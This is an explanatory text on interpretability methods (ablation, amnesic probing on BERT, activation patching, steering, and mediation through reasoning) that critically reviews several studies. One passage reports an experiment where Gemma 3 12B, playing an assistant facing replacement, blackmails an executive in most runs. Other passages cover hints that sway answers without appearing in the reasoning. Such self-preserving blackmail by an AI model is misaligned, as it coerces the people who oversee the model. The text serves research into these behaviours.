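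Setting a score to zero can also do more than remove information. Suppose the harm score averages 10 on requests that the model refuses and 6 on requests that it answers. Zero is far below both, so zero ablation makes every request look much more harmless than a typical harmless one. The model might then stop refusing because the score is extreme, which is an effect of steering.

Mean ablation avoids this by giving every prompt the average score, m:

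x′ = x − (v · x)v + mv

With equal numbers of both kinds of request, m is 8. The score no longer distinguishes between requests, but it stays at a normal level. With a dataset in which the model refused nine requests in ten, m would be 9.6 and the ablation would push the answered requests towards refusal. Researchers can ablate a whole component in the same two ways, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average.

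Deleting one direction rarely removes everything a probe could find, since a new probe can often use weaker clues that remain. Iterative nullspace projection addresses this by training a linear probe, deleting the directions it uses, and repeating this on what is left until no probe does better than guessing the most common label.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) founded this kind of test, using repeated removal. The researchers studied BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides. They deleted six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's final activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

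| Property deleted | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
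| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any deletion, BERT's predictions were right about 94% of the time, because in this test its input included the word it had to predict. Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet deleting this information very slightly improved BERT's predictions. The study's main finding is that a probe's accuracy on a property is a poor guide to whether the model's predictions depend on it.

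Elazar and colleagues also report a rank correlation of only 0.085 between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion. But with six properties, only a correlation close to 1 would have been statistically significant, so the two phrase results are better evidence. In their table, the more directions they deleted for a property, the more accuracy fell, without exception across the six. They warn that the method therefore can't rank the properties by importance.

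The result for phrases applies only to the last step, where BERT predicts a word from its final activations. When the researchers masked the word, deleting phrase starts from the final activations lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points. Deleting the same information from earlier layers had the largest effect around layers 5 to 7. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in the middle of its computation and make little use of them by the end.

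A second control tests whether the deletion removed anything besides the property. The researchers gave BERT the correct label for each word and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for 12-class part of speech, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, where deleting 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations had evidently removed other information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these tests and compared gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, which runs from the average activation of all the other classes to the average of that class. LEACE also needs few directions and comes with a proof that it removes all the linear information about the property. These are BERT's word accuracies after each deletion:

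| Property deleted | Repeated removal | Equally many random directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

In two of the three cases, deleting random directions did more damage than repeated removal, so the large drops are not evidence that BERT depends on those properties. But the random control was also uninformative in these cases. For grammatical relations, it deleted 779 random directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. That should leave nothing, so no targeted deletion could do more damage.

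The gentler methods give a clearer answer because they deleted at most 45 directions, and deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94%. BERT seems to rely on information about grammatical relations, but removing it lowers accuracy by about 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study.

### When deletion changes nothing

If a deletion has no effect, the model may still use the signal. Another route may carry the same information, as in the version of the two-number model where the answer depends on e + s. Later layers can also rebuild what the researcher deleted. Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information (12 classes) at one of BERT's first seven layers, then trained new probes on the layers above. These probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After deletions in the later layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. The later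 layers could restore the information because they still had access to the neighbouring words and because the deletion had removed only what a linear probe can find.

The second limitation applies to all the methods above. In the earlier example where the answer is "yes" if two numbers match, the difference of means is zero, so there is no direction to delete and the model still answers perfectly. A researcher can partly check for this by training a more flexible probe on the activations after the deletion. If the probe still predicts the property, the deletion was incomplete.

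Steering a signal can have a strong effect even when an attempt to remove it has none. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen3.5-0.8B questions, each with two documents that supported different answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year of Ireland's independence. The model often answered from one document without mentioning the other. They took the difference between the average activations for answers from each document. At layer 13, this direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.994, and it still worked when they swapped the order of the documents.

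The near-perfect score came from probes on the tokens of the answer itself. Probes at the end of the prompt were much weaker, so the score doesn't show an early choice, and part of it may reflect the words the model was writing. The steering results are stronger evidence that the signal affects the answer. Without steering, the model answered from the second document in 51.5% of 200 cases. Steering along the direction raised this to 74.7% of the answers that clearly followed one document, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

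The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B. Steering changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction. Steering changed the wording of the response in 83 runs, so most of its effects were not on the choice. But 27 of the 28 changes in choice went in the intended direction, which random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce.

Assefa and Cho also found about 156 neurons in Qwen whose outputs feed this direction. The combined output of those in earlier layers predicted the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.934. However, subtracting or rescaling this sparse signal left the model's behaviour close to normal. The researchers give no figures for this test and treat the neurons only as a clue to where the signal comes from. The intervention may have removed only part of the layer-13 signal, since the neurons' output correlates with it at only 0.755.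 Or the model's preference may exist before these neurons act. In a separate analysis of 30 questions, a preference for one answer's first word could be detected using the model's output layer at a median of layer 4.5, whereas the neurons' signal appeared at layer 11.

### When deletion breaks the model

Deleting a signal at every layer prevents later layers from rebuilding it, but also damages the model more. An informal experiment, posted online by a single author in 2026, shows how this damage can be mistaken for success. Gemma 3 12B played an AI assistant that learns that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. In repeated runs with the same prompt, the model blackmailed him about two-thirds of the time.

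The prompt was the same in every run, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising it. At the point where the model's reasoning first mentioned its leverage, no probe reliably beat chance at predicting blackmail after correction for testing all 48 layers. By the end of the reasoning, probes could distinguish runs that led to blackmail from runs that didn't, with an AUROC of about 0.74.

The author then steered against the blackmail direction at three layers. The blackmail rate fell from 67% to between 53% and 60%, which is within the noise for 15 to 20 runs per condition. Deleting the direction from all 48 layers reduced the rate to 0%, but only because the model could no longer write an email of any kind. All 15 responses were strings of meaningless words that continued until they reached the length limit.

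Deleting random directions also broke the model in three of five attempts. This is odd because each Gemma 3 12B activation has 3,840 numbers, so a random direction would typically account for about 1.6% of an activation's length. The cause could be a few very large numbers in Gemma's activations or a fault in the procedure. Either way, the ablation doesn't show whether the model needs the signal, since the experiment has no condition in which the signal was absent and the model still worked.

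The steering result also doesn't rule out steering the blackmail decision. The author built another direction from 20 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker was desperate or calm. Steering towards calm at layer 16 reduced blackmail to 13%, and every response was still coherent. Steering towards desperation raised it to 80%, only about two more runs in 15. This direction has a cosine of about 0.75 with the blackmail direction, so the two overlap heavily. The author doesn't know whether the emotional content or just the choice of layer and strength made the difference, and had no random control at that strength.

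An ablation study should measure separately whether the behaviour disappears and whether the model still functions. If deleting a harm signal cuts refusals from 90% to zero, the researcher should check that the model now answers the requests and that it performs as well as before on tasks unrelated to harm.

### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching reduces the risk of unnatural values by using an activation that the model has actually produced. Researchers call the run that supplies the activation clean and the run that receives it corrupt. Recovery is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copy transfers:

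R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Each term is a measure of the output, such as the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If that is +2 in the clean run, −10 in the corrupt run and +0.6 after the patch, then

R = (0.6 + 10) / (2 + 10) = 10.6 / 12 ≈ 0.88

The patch transferred 88% of the difference and changed the answer from "no" to "yes". But a high recovery doesn't always mean the answer changed. A patched score of −1 would give a recovery of 0.75, and the model would still answer "no".

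The formula is unreliable when the two runs have similar scores. If the clean score is −9.5 and the corrupt score is −10, a patch that moves the score by one unit has a recovery of 2. Researchers usually exclude such pairs, and they should report how many they excluded.

Patching a whole activation transfers everything that differs between the runs, including the next word, as in the swap that changed which candidate Qwen3.5-4B named but not its final answer. To test a particular signal, a researcher can copy only the score along one direction, v:

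x′ = x + (v · x_clean − v · x)v

where x is the activation in the corrupt run. This is more specific, but it can produce a combination that never occurs naturally, because the rest of the activation still comes from the corrupt run. In the model by Makelov and colleagues that outputs its own input, such a patch changes the output through a number that is always zero in normal runs.

In their experiments on GPT-2 Small, patching one part of a feed-forward layer's activation cut the model's preference for the correct name by 47% but flipped only 4% of answers. When they patched the layer's entire activation, the preference rose by 8%. One part of the layer appeared to transfer the signal but the whole layer did not, which is a useful warning sign.

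They then patched a direction in the residual stream and got consistent results:

| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part that the relevant later components can read | 13.5% | 128% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 124% |

Each figure is the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, and a value above 100% means the preference reversed. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carried the signal.

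Both directions in this table came from a search for a direction that changes the answer when patched. Such a search can succeed almost anywhere. It even found an effective direction after the feed-forward layer's weights were replaced with random numbers. A direction found this way therefore needs evidence beyond the effect of patching it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that sensible explanations can meet the definition of an illusion. They attribute the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree partly about which description of a network counts as the true one. Makelov and colleagues note that the feed-forward layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, so patching one would reveal it. They consider this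 unlikely, partly because the same pattern would have to occur in a great many layers. On either view, the direction's effect in the patched run differs from its effect in a normal run, where the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing.

### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz used both ablation and patching on moral verdicts in *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They compared two versions of Gemma-3-4B, one only pretrained to predict text and the other also instruction-tuned to act as an assistant.

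The test set has 100 moral dilemmas, half from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. The researchers wrote each one in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. In one dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version presents this as loyalty, and the condemning version presents it as masters using a man who couldn't refuse. For each version, the researchers measured the model's score (logit) for "Yes" minus its score for "No". The judgement shift is this difference for the sympathetic version minus its value for the condemning one.

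| Measurement | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average judgement shift | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval for the shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Alignment cosine at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Patching and ablation results | None reported | Reported |

A shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by nearly 200,000. Some very large shifts raise the average considerably, though, and the median was +6.83. Of the 17 dilemmas where the shift wasn't positive, 15 had a sympathetic version narrated by the wrongdoer. Without dilemmas of this kind, the average rises to +15.22.

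A probe could read the framing almost equally well in both models, but only the tuned model's verdict depended on it. The probe may have used fairly superficial features, since its accuracy was at least 0.85 at every layer and the two framings sometimes have different narrators. In one dilemma about mass killing, the killer narrates the sympathetic version and a child victim narrates the condemning one. The shift in verdict doesn't seem to depend only on style, since it was +10.78 on ten dilemmas with matched length, register and emotional vocabulary. Replacing the names in 40 of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas reduced their shift from +8.96 to +6.19, so some of the effect may come from what the model knows about the characters.

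The alignment cosine compares two directions. The first is the average activation for sympathetic versions minus the average for condemning ones. The second is the output layer's vector for "Yes" minus its vector for "No". A positive cosine means that sympathetic framing moves the activation towards "Yes". In the tuned model, the cosine stayed below 0.05 until layer 22 and peaked at 0.31 at layer 25. In the pretrained model, it stayed between about -0.05 and 0.05. Two random directions in activations of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The paper emphasises that the tuned model's cosine at layer 25 is 8.4 times larger than the pretrained model's, but this ratio isn't very meaningful because the pretrained value is so close to zero.

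In the tuned model, the alignment also held for eight other pairs of evaluative words, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", with an average peak of 0.14, compared with 0.04 for neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". When the researchers reframed non-moral experiences like meals and weather, the cosine at layer 25 was only 0.02. The cosine measures geometry and doesn't test whether the model uses the framing.

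For the patching test, the researchers ran the tuned model on one version, copied its activation at the last token of the prompt, and inserted it into the model's run on the other version. They excluded pairs whose scores differed by less than 2, which left 83 pairs. At layer 20 of 34, recovery was 0.89 when they copied from the condemning version into the sympathetic one, and 0.52 when they copied the other way. The researchers attribute the difference to the model's tendency to condemn, since even the abstract versions averaged about −8. With a stricter cut-off of 4, the recoveries fell to 0.79 and 0.23, so the weaker one depends heavily on which pairs are included.

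At the final layer, this patch would always have a recovery of 1, because the model computes its answer from the last token alone. Layer 20 is more informative because later layers can still attend to the rest of the prompt, which keeps its original framing. The result shows that by layer 20, the last token already contains much of what determines the verdict. Because the researchers copied the whole activation, the result doesn't show that the framing direction is the relevant part.

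The rank-four ablation is more specific. The researchers took the difference between the two versions' activations for each dilemma, found the four directions that best captured these differences, and deleted them. They repeated this after removing any overlap between the four directions and the "Yes" minus "No" direction. The table shows how much each deletion reduced the judgement shift in the tuned model:

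| Layer | "Yes" minus "No" direction | Four framing directions | Four framing directions, overlap removed | Largest of 20 random sets of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20% | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| 25 | 65% | 99% | 82% | 5% |
| 28 | 81% | 94% | 52% | 29% |

At layer 20, the tuned model's verdict depends on framing information that is mostly separate from the direction for the answer. By layer 28, the two overlap much more. This fits the paper's account that the model first represents the framing and later converts it into a judgement.

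The random control is too weak. The four framing directions are, by design, the ones along which the two versions differ most, so deleting them makes the two runs more alike whatever those differences mean. A harder control would be to write each dilemma in the past and present tense, find the four directions that best separate those versions, and delete them instead. A model damaged by the deletion could also show a smaller shift, because it might give both versions the same score. The random deletions make damage a less likely explanation, but they don't show that the model could still judge other moral questions normally.

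The researchers also looked for the attention heads that carry the effect of the framing into the answer. They selected the ten heads whose output moved most towards "Yes" under sympathetic framing and replaced each head's output with its average. They used this mean ablation because zeroing the outputs would give the residual stream an unusual size. The shift fell from 12.18 to 5.04, a reduction of 59%. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers left it at 12.41 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95 across ten draws. Ablating ten other heads that worked in the opposite direction raised the shift to 14.65.

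This is strong evidence that the first ten heads contribute to the tuned model's shift, even though the researchers chose and tested them on the same 100 dilemmas. Ablating both groups together changed the shift by −4.67, which matches the sum of the separate effects, −7.14 and +2.47, to two decimal places. There is no sign that either group compensates for the loss of the other. Such close agreement is surprising, though, because some of these heads take input from others.

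The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim about the pretrained model, that the framing "has no causal effect on its judgment". None of the reported patching or ablation results come from that model. The evidence is that its judgements don't shift with the framing and its alignment cosine is low, and both are weaker evidence than a failed intervention. A model trained only to predict text may not treat the prompt as a question to answer. Its scores for "Yes" and "No" might then be unaffected by the framing because they don't depend on the dilemma at all. Comparing those scores for obviously right and obviously wrong acts would test this. If they differ, the lack of a framing effect would be stronger evidence for the abstract's claim.

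The researchers could have steered the pretrained model along its framing direction, at the natural distance between the two averages and at larger strengths, and measured the change in its scores. If the scores didn't move, but did move when the model was pushed along the "Yes" minus "No" direction, the claim that the pretrained model doesn't use the framing would have much better support. Repeating their patching test on this model would have left them very few pairs, because the test requires a difference of 2 points and the model's 95% interval implies that the shift for a single dilemma typically varies by only about 0.6.

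The comparison also covers only one pair of models, Gemma-3-4B and its pretrained version, although all ten instruction-tuned models in the study, from three families, showed a positive shift. The size of the cosine didn't predict the size of the shift. Llama-3.1-8B had a peak cosine of 0.25, not far below Gemma-3-4B's 0.31, but its judgement shift was only +3.60.

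## Intervening early and then leaving the model alone

The patching test on moral dilemmas changed the activation at the last token of the prompt and measured the verdict at that same token. A model that reasons first may write hundreds of tokens between an early signal and its answer. To show that the early signal affects the answer, a researcher has to change the signal early and then let the model finish undisturbed.

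Steering that continues to the end can't show that an early signal drives the outcome. Suppose a model recomputes its leaning, e, at every token from the words so far, and only the value of e at the last token sets the answer. If the prompt strongly favours one answer, a probe on e before the reasoning will predict that answer well. Steering e at every token flips the answer, but steering it only before the reasoning does nothing, because no later computation uses the early value. Cox and colleagues steered at every token the model wrote, so their results fit this case as well as one in which the early signal matters.

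### Two routes to the answer

After a push ends, it can still affect the answer in two ways. One is through the written reasoning, because the push changes which words the model writes, and those words influence what it writes next.

The other route is through stored activations rather than the text. At each layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector from each token's activation. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to set a weight for each earlier token, then adds up the values with those weights. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A push at an early token changes the keys and values that higher layers compute for that token, and the model can still use these altered vectors when processing later tokens, long after the push has stopped.

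To block the text route, a researcher can keep the early push but make the model continue from reasoning it wrote without the push. To block the cache route, they can take the reasoning the model wrote under the push and rerun the model on it from the beginning without the push, which recomputes every key and value.

Even when the reasoning text is held fixed, intervening on earlier tokens changes the activations at the reasoning tokens, because they attend to those earlier tokens. The effect that bypasses the text therefore includes any change in what the model computes but doesn't write while it processes the reasoning.

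The layer where a push is applied also determines how it can affect later output. Kazei's push at the final layer could do so only through the next word, because no layers remain above it to compute altered keys and values.

### Measuring each route

Suppose a model answers a moral question "yes" with probability 0.9. A researcher pushes its activations towards "no" at the end of the prompt, stops, and measures the probability of "yes" under four conditions:

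| Early push | Reasoning text | Probability of "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | Original | 0.9 |
| Yes | Regenerated after the push | 0.4 |
| Yes | Original | 0.8 |
| No | Regenerated after the push | 0.5 |

These give three effects:

total effect = 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5

effect with the text held fixed = 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1

effect of the changed text alone = 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4

The early signal has a large effect here, mostly through the reasoning text. A researcher who measured the effect only with that text held fixed would conclude that the signal hardly matters. Since the reasoning varies from run to run, each probability should be averaged over many samples.

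The definitions come from causal mediation analysis, a general method for dividing an effect between routes. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied it to written reasoning by changing the question instead of the activations, for example by changing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to ask about Neptune. They measured the direct effect by comparing the answers to the two questions when the model is given the same reasoning for both. They measured the indirect effect by keeping the question and swapping in the reasoning written for the other one. Kudo and colleagues measured a direct effect, since their patches to arithmetic problems left the reasoning text unchanged.

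In the invented example the two parts add up to the total, but this isn't always so. Suppose the answer changes only if the stored activations and the text both favour "no". Each part is then zero, even though the total effect is −0.5. If either one alone is enough to change the answer, each part is −0.5 and they sum to −1.0.

The parts may also add up to the total effect on one scale but not on another. In log-odds, the total effect in the table is −2.60, but the parts are −0.81 and −2.20, which sum to −3.01. A study should therefore report all four conditions rather than infer one route's effect by subtracting the other's from the total.

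### What the changed text can carry

A reader can't rule out the text route by checking whether the reasoning mentions the influence. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the reasoning didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time, for every model, dataset and type of hint they tested.

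Their mediation analysis showed that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint, so an unmentioned hint may still have worked through the reasoning. A simpler test also suggests that such reasoning often affects the answer. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, more than 20% of answers changed in many settings, and about 60% changed in one setting with Llama-3.2-3B. This test is weaker evidence about the hint, because deleting the reasoning also removes everything else in it.

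The text route can also steer a model without any change to its activations. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, had models write several candidates for each sentence. After each candidate, a probe used the model's activations to estimate how likely it was to behave in a certain way later, and the researchers kept the candidate with the best score. In GPT-OSS-20B, this method worked on two tests where activation steering had failed and did about as well as activation steering on four others.

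Seemingly trivial differences in wording can matter, as in the resampling experiments with different opening sentences. In one of Kortukov and colleagues' examples, a model complied with a request in 70% of continuations when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". Each rate comes from ten continuations, so the difference could be chance.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that an intervention's effect on refusals depends on whether the model regenerates its reasoning.

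### A hidden push that changes a later choice

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) asked whether models act on the valence of their own internal states, meaning how good or bad those states are. This question bears on whether the welfare of AI systems matters. They separated the two routes for an evaluative signal and stopped the intervention before the model chose.

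They built the direction from short first-person passages, half depicting positive states such as contentment and relief, and half depicting negative ones such as dread and frustration. They averaged the activations over each passage at the model's middle layer and subtracted the negative mean from the positive mean. They then removed the ten directions along which activations for neutral passages varied most, to reduce the influence of ordinary variation between texts.

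Each session of the first experiment used two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. Over 12 turns, the model visited each zone six times and wrote a few sentences about its experience there. The researchers pushed along the valence direction throughout the turns for one zone, chosen at random, and left the other alone. They then switched off the push and asked the model which zone it would continue in. They measured its preference as

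m = log P(pushed zone) − log P(other zone)

which is zero if the model has no preference.

A positive push made the descriptions more pleasant and a negative push made them more distressing, so the model could have based its choice on its own words. To measure this, Berg and Kaiser recomputed the cache by running the model on the same transcript with no push. The preference that remained was the effect of the text. The difference in m between the original and recomputed caches was the effect of the hidden states.

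These two effects always add up to the total preference, because both use the altered text. In the invented example, the equivalent hidden effect is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, measured on the regenerated reasoning instead of the original. This result doesn't show whether the push would have the same effect on ordinary text.

In the second experiment, the model wrote all 12 descriptions without a push. The researchers then ran it on the finished transcript, pushing only at the tokens of one zone's turns while it built the cache. They turned the push off before the model chose. The text was the same at every strength and sign of the push, so only the stored activations could cause a difference in the choice.

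In OLMo-2-32B, the model that Berg and Kaiser studied most closely, both routes affected the choice. The preference rose steadily with the strength of the push in 300 sessions of the first experiment and 160 of the second. The hidden effect was about the same size in the two experiments. Berg and Kaiser also compared the two kinds of text directly in all seven of their models, and the hidden effect differed detectably in three, by 11% to 16%. The effects of the two routes are therefore nearly additive.

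In the one session the paper gives in detail, m was 1.78 without a push, so the model favoured one zone with a probability of about 86%. Pushing towards positive valence during that zone's turns raised m to 3.53, or about 97%. The odds changed substantially, but the model named the same zone both times. The steady rise across sessions is much better evidence than this example.

### How specific the effect is

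Five of the seven models showed a robust hidden effect. The exceptions were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-3-27B tended to avoid a pushed zone whatever the direction of the push. Berg and Kaiser varied the fixed-text experiment to test other explanations:

| Change to the experiment | Explanation it tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push in random directions of equal size | Any disturbance changes the choice | In OLMo-2-32B, much smaller effects, centred near zero |
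| Push along indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow directions | Any meaningful direction changes it | Smaller effects than valence in the five models |
| Ask which zone to avoid | The push makes the model more likely to name that zone | The effect reverses wherever there was one |
| Ask the model to repeat its first description of a zone | The push corrupts what the model retrieves about the zone | Accuracy stays stable in five of the seven models |
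| Leave only the zone names, with empty replies | The push needs a description to act on | The effect exceeds all 24 random directions in six models |

Asking which zone to avoid is particularly useful, for the same reason as Jiang and colleagues' inverted question, which asked whether an answer was incorrect.

The indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow directions are a stronger control than random ones, but they don't work equally well in every model. In OLMo-2-32B, all three shifted answers about the model's surroundings as intended in a separate check. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing towards "indoor" made the model favour "outdoor", and pushing towards "outdoor" also had the wrong effect, so the indoor–outdoor control is harder to interpret in that model.

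A further test set the text against the stored activations. The researchers took descriptions written while the model was pushed in one direction, then pushed it in the opposite direction while it rebuilt its cache. This could reverse the model's preference, making it favour the zone with the less pleasant description. So the stored activations can outweigh the text, at least under a strong push.

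At full strength, the push was 30% of the typical length of an activation in OLMo-2-32B and 70% in Mistral-Small-24B. Pushes this large raise the usual concern that they put the model in an unnatural state. However, Berg and Kaiser tried weaker pushes in three models and could still detect the effect at one thirty-second of full strength, or about 1% of the typical activation length in OLMo-2-32B. They repeated the push over six turns, so the model still had many altered tokens to attend to.

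In one variation, a character called Maya visited the zones, and the researchers pushed only during descriptions of her visits. The model then chose for itself. In OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, pushing during Maya's visits shifted the choice about as much as pushing during the model's own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 on the main measure. The stored signal therefore seems to mark the zone as good or bad, whoever visited it. This shows that a hidden evaluation affects the choice, but it weakens the case that the model is acting on how it was itself doing in the zone.

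Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo-2-32B tools to apply or remove the push. The model removed a strong negative push on about 35% of turns, a random one on about 7% and a positive one on 4% to 5%. It rarely applied a positive push to itself. The push was active while the model decided whether to remove it, so the removal rates can't show the effect of an earlier state.

### Before and after preference training

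To find out when in training the effect arises, Berg and Kaiser compared four versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages. The base model had only learned to predict text. The second version had also trained on example replies, and the third on pairs of replies with one marked as preferred (direct preference optimisation). The fourth was the finished assistant. All four processed the same transcripts, which the finished assistant had written under a push, and received the same push at the same tokens.

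The hidden effect was close to zero in the base model and still small after training on example replies. Most of it appeared during preference training, and the last stage added nothing detectable. The valence direction hardly changed across these versions. The researchers extracted it separately from each one, and every pair of directions had a cosine above 0.995. The base model therefore already represented valence in much the same way, but its choices did not depend on it.

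The base model may also not have treated the final prompt as a request to choose. The visible text, like the cache, had little effect on the base model's answers, and its effect grew over the same stages. A model that barely favours a pleasantly described place over a frightening one is unlikely to reveal a hidden preference, whatever its cache contains. Preference training may have connected valence to choice, as Berg and Kaiser suggest, or it may have taught the model to answer such questions using any evaluation available to it. The comparison of moral framing in the two versions of Gemma-3-4B had the same problem.

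In all these experiments the researchers imposed the signal, so the results show that an early evaluative state *can* govern a later choice when nothing in the text reveals it, but not that the states that arise in ordinary runs do so. To test that, a researcher could have the model describe pleasant and unpleasant zones without imposing a signal, then delete the valence direction while the model rebuilds its cache. If the model's preference for the pleasant zones weakened, the natural signal would be contributing to that preference through the cache.

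The model also chose immediately after the last description, without reasoning first. Reasoning might weaken a stored signal by adding other considerations, or strengthen it by putting it into words.

### A push that continues through the reasoning

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the stronger claim that a single direction, the Valence-Assent Axis, represents a model's judgments of both what is good and what is true, and that this evaluation directs the model's reasoning. In their account, the model generates an argument to fit the evaluation.

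They derived the axis from 134 value statements, such as the claim that abortion should be legal. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supported about as many of these as it opposed. They recorded the activation at the last token before each answer and took the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't use the model's answers as labels. With balanced statements, the model's stance was the largest source of variation. At layer 28 of 48, scores on the axis correlated with the model's decisions at 0.89, although the axis accounted for only 26% of the variation in the activations.

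Pushing along the axis also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. It shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana".

To connect value with truth, Lu and colleagues built a second axis from true and false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet. Scores on the two axes correlated at 0.995 across these statements. This high correlation doesn't show that the axes point the same way. In the two-number model, scores on e and s correlate perfectly even though the directions are at right angles and only one affects the answer. The steering results are better evidence of a shared mechanism, because steering along the axis built from value statements also changed answers to factual questions.

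In the main test of reasoning, the model wrote an explanation and then an answer to each of 30 questions about the alphabetical order of two words and 30 factual questions. Pushing the model towards the wrong answer lowered its accuracy on both sets. It often produced what Lu and colleagues call coherent hallucinations, in which the answer follows from the reasoning but the reasoning is false. For example, the model justified placing "ice" before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h".

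They estimated how the push changed the odds of a coherent hallucination relative to sound reasoning. Compared with no push, the strongest push towards the correct answer divided these odds by about 11 in the alphabetical task and 19 in the factual one. Stronger pushes towards the wrong answer made coherent hallucinations more likely in all eight models they tested.

The push also shifted open-ended arguments. On 30 debatable statements, such as the claim that aliens have visited Earth, it changed the stance of both the reasoning and the conclusion. The model could often argue soundly for the position it was pushed towards, but less reliably under the strongest pushes. A judge model rated 67% of its arguments as sound when it was pushed hardest towards opposition, and 37% when it was pushed hardest towards support.

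These results show that the direction affects what the model writes in its reasoning, but not that an evaluation comes first and the reasoning follows it. Lu and colleagues add the push to the whole sequence of tokens, and their main text and methods describe no condition in which it stops before the reasoning or the answer. The push is still active when the model writes that "i" comes before "h", so it could produce this false premise directly, as with Cox and colleagues' confabulations.

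Some of their results also suggest that the push can change the answer without acting through the reasoning. The push still strongly affected accuracy when the model had to answer before writing any reasoning. In the factual task, pushing towards the wrong answer produced more cases where the reasoning was correct but the answer contradicted it, much like the non-entailment cases in Cox and colleagues' study. On the debatable statements, the push moved the stance of the conclusion more than that of the reasoning.

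A fairer test would push the model only while it processes the question, then measure the same four conditions as in the invented example. If the evaluation directs the reasoning, false premises should still appear after the push ends, and the model should give more wrong answers when it processes that reasoning from the beginning without a push. If the false premises disappear once the push stops, the ones that Lu and colleagues observed depended on pushing the model while it wrote them.
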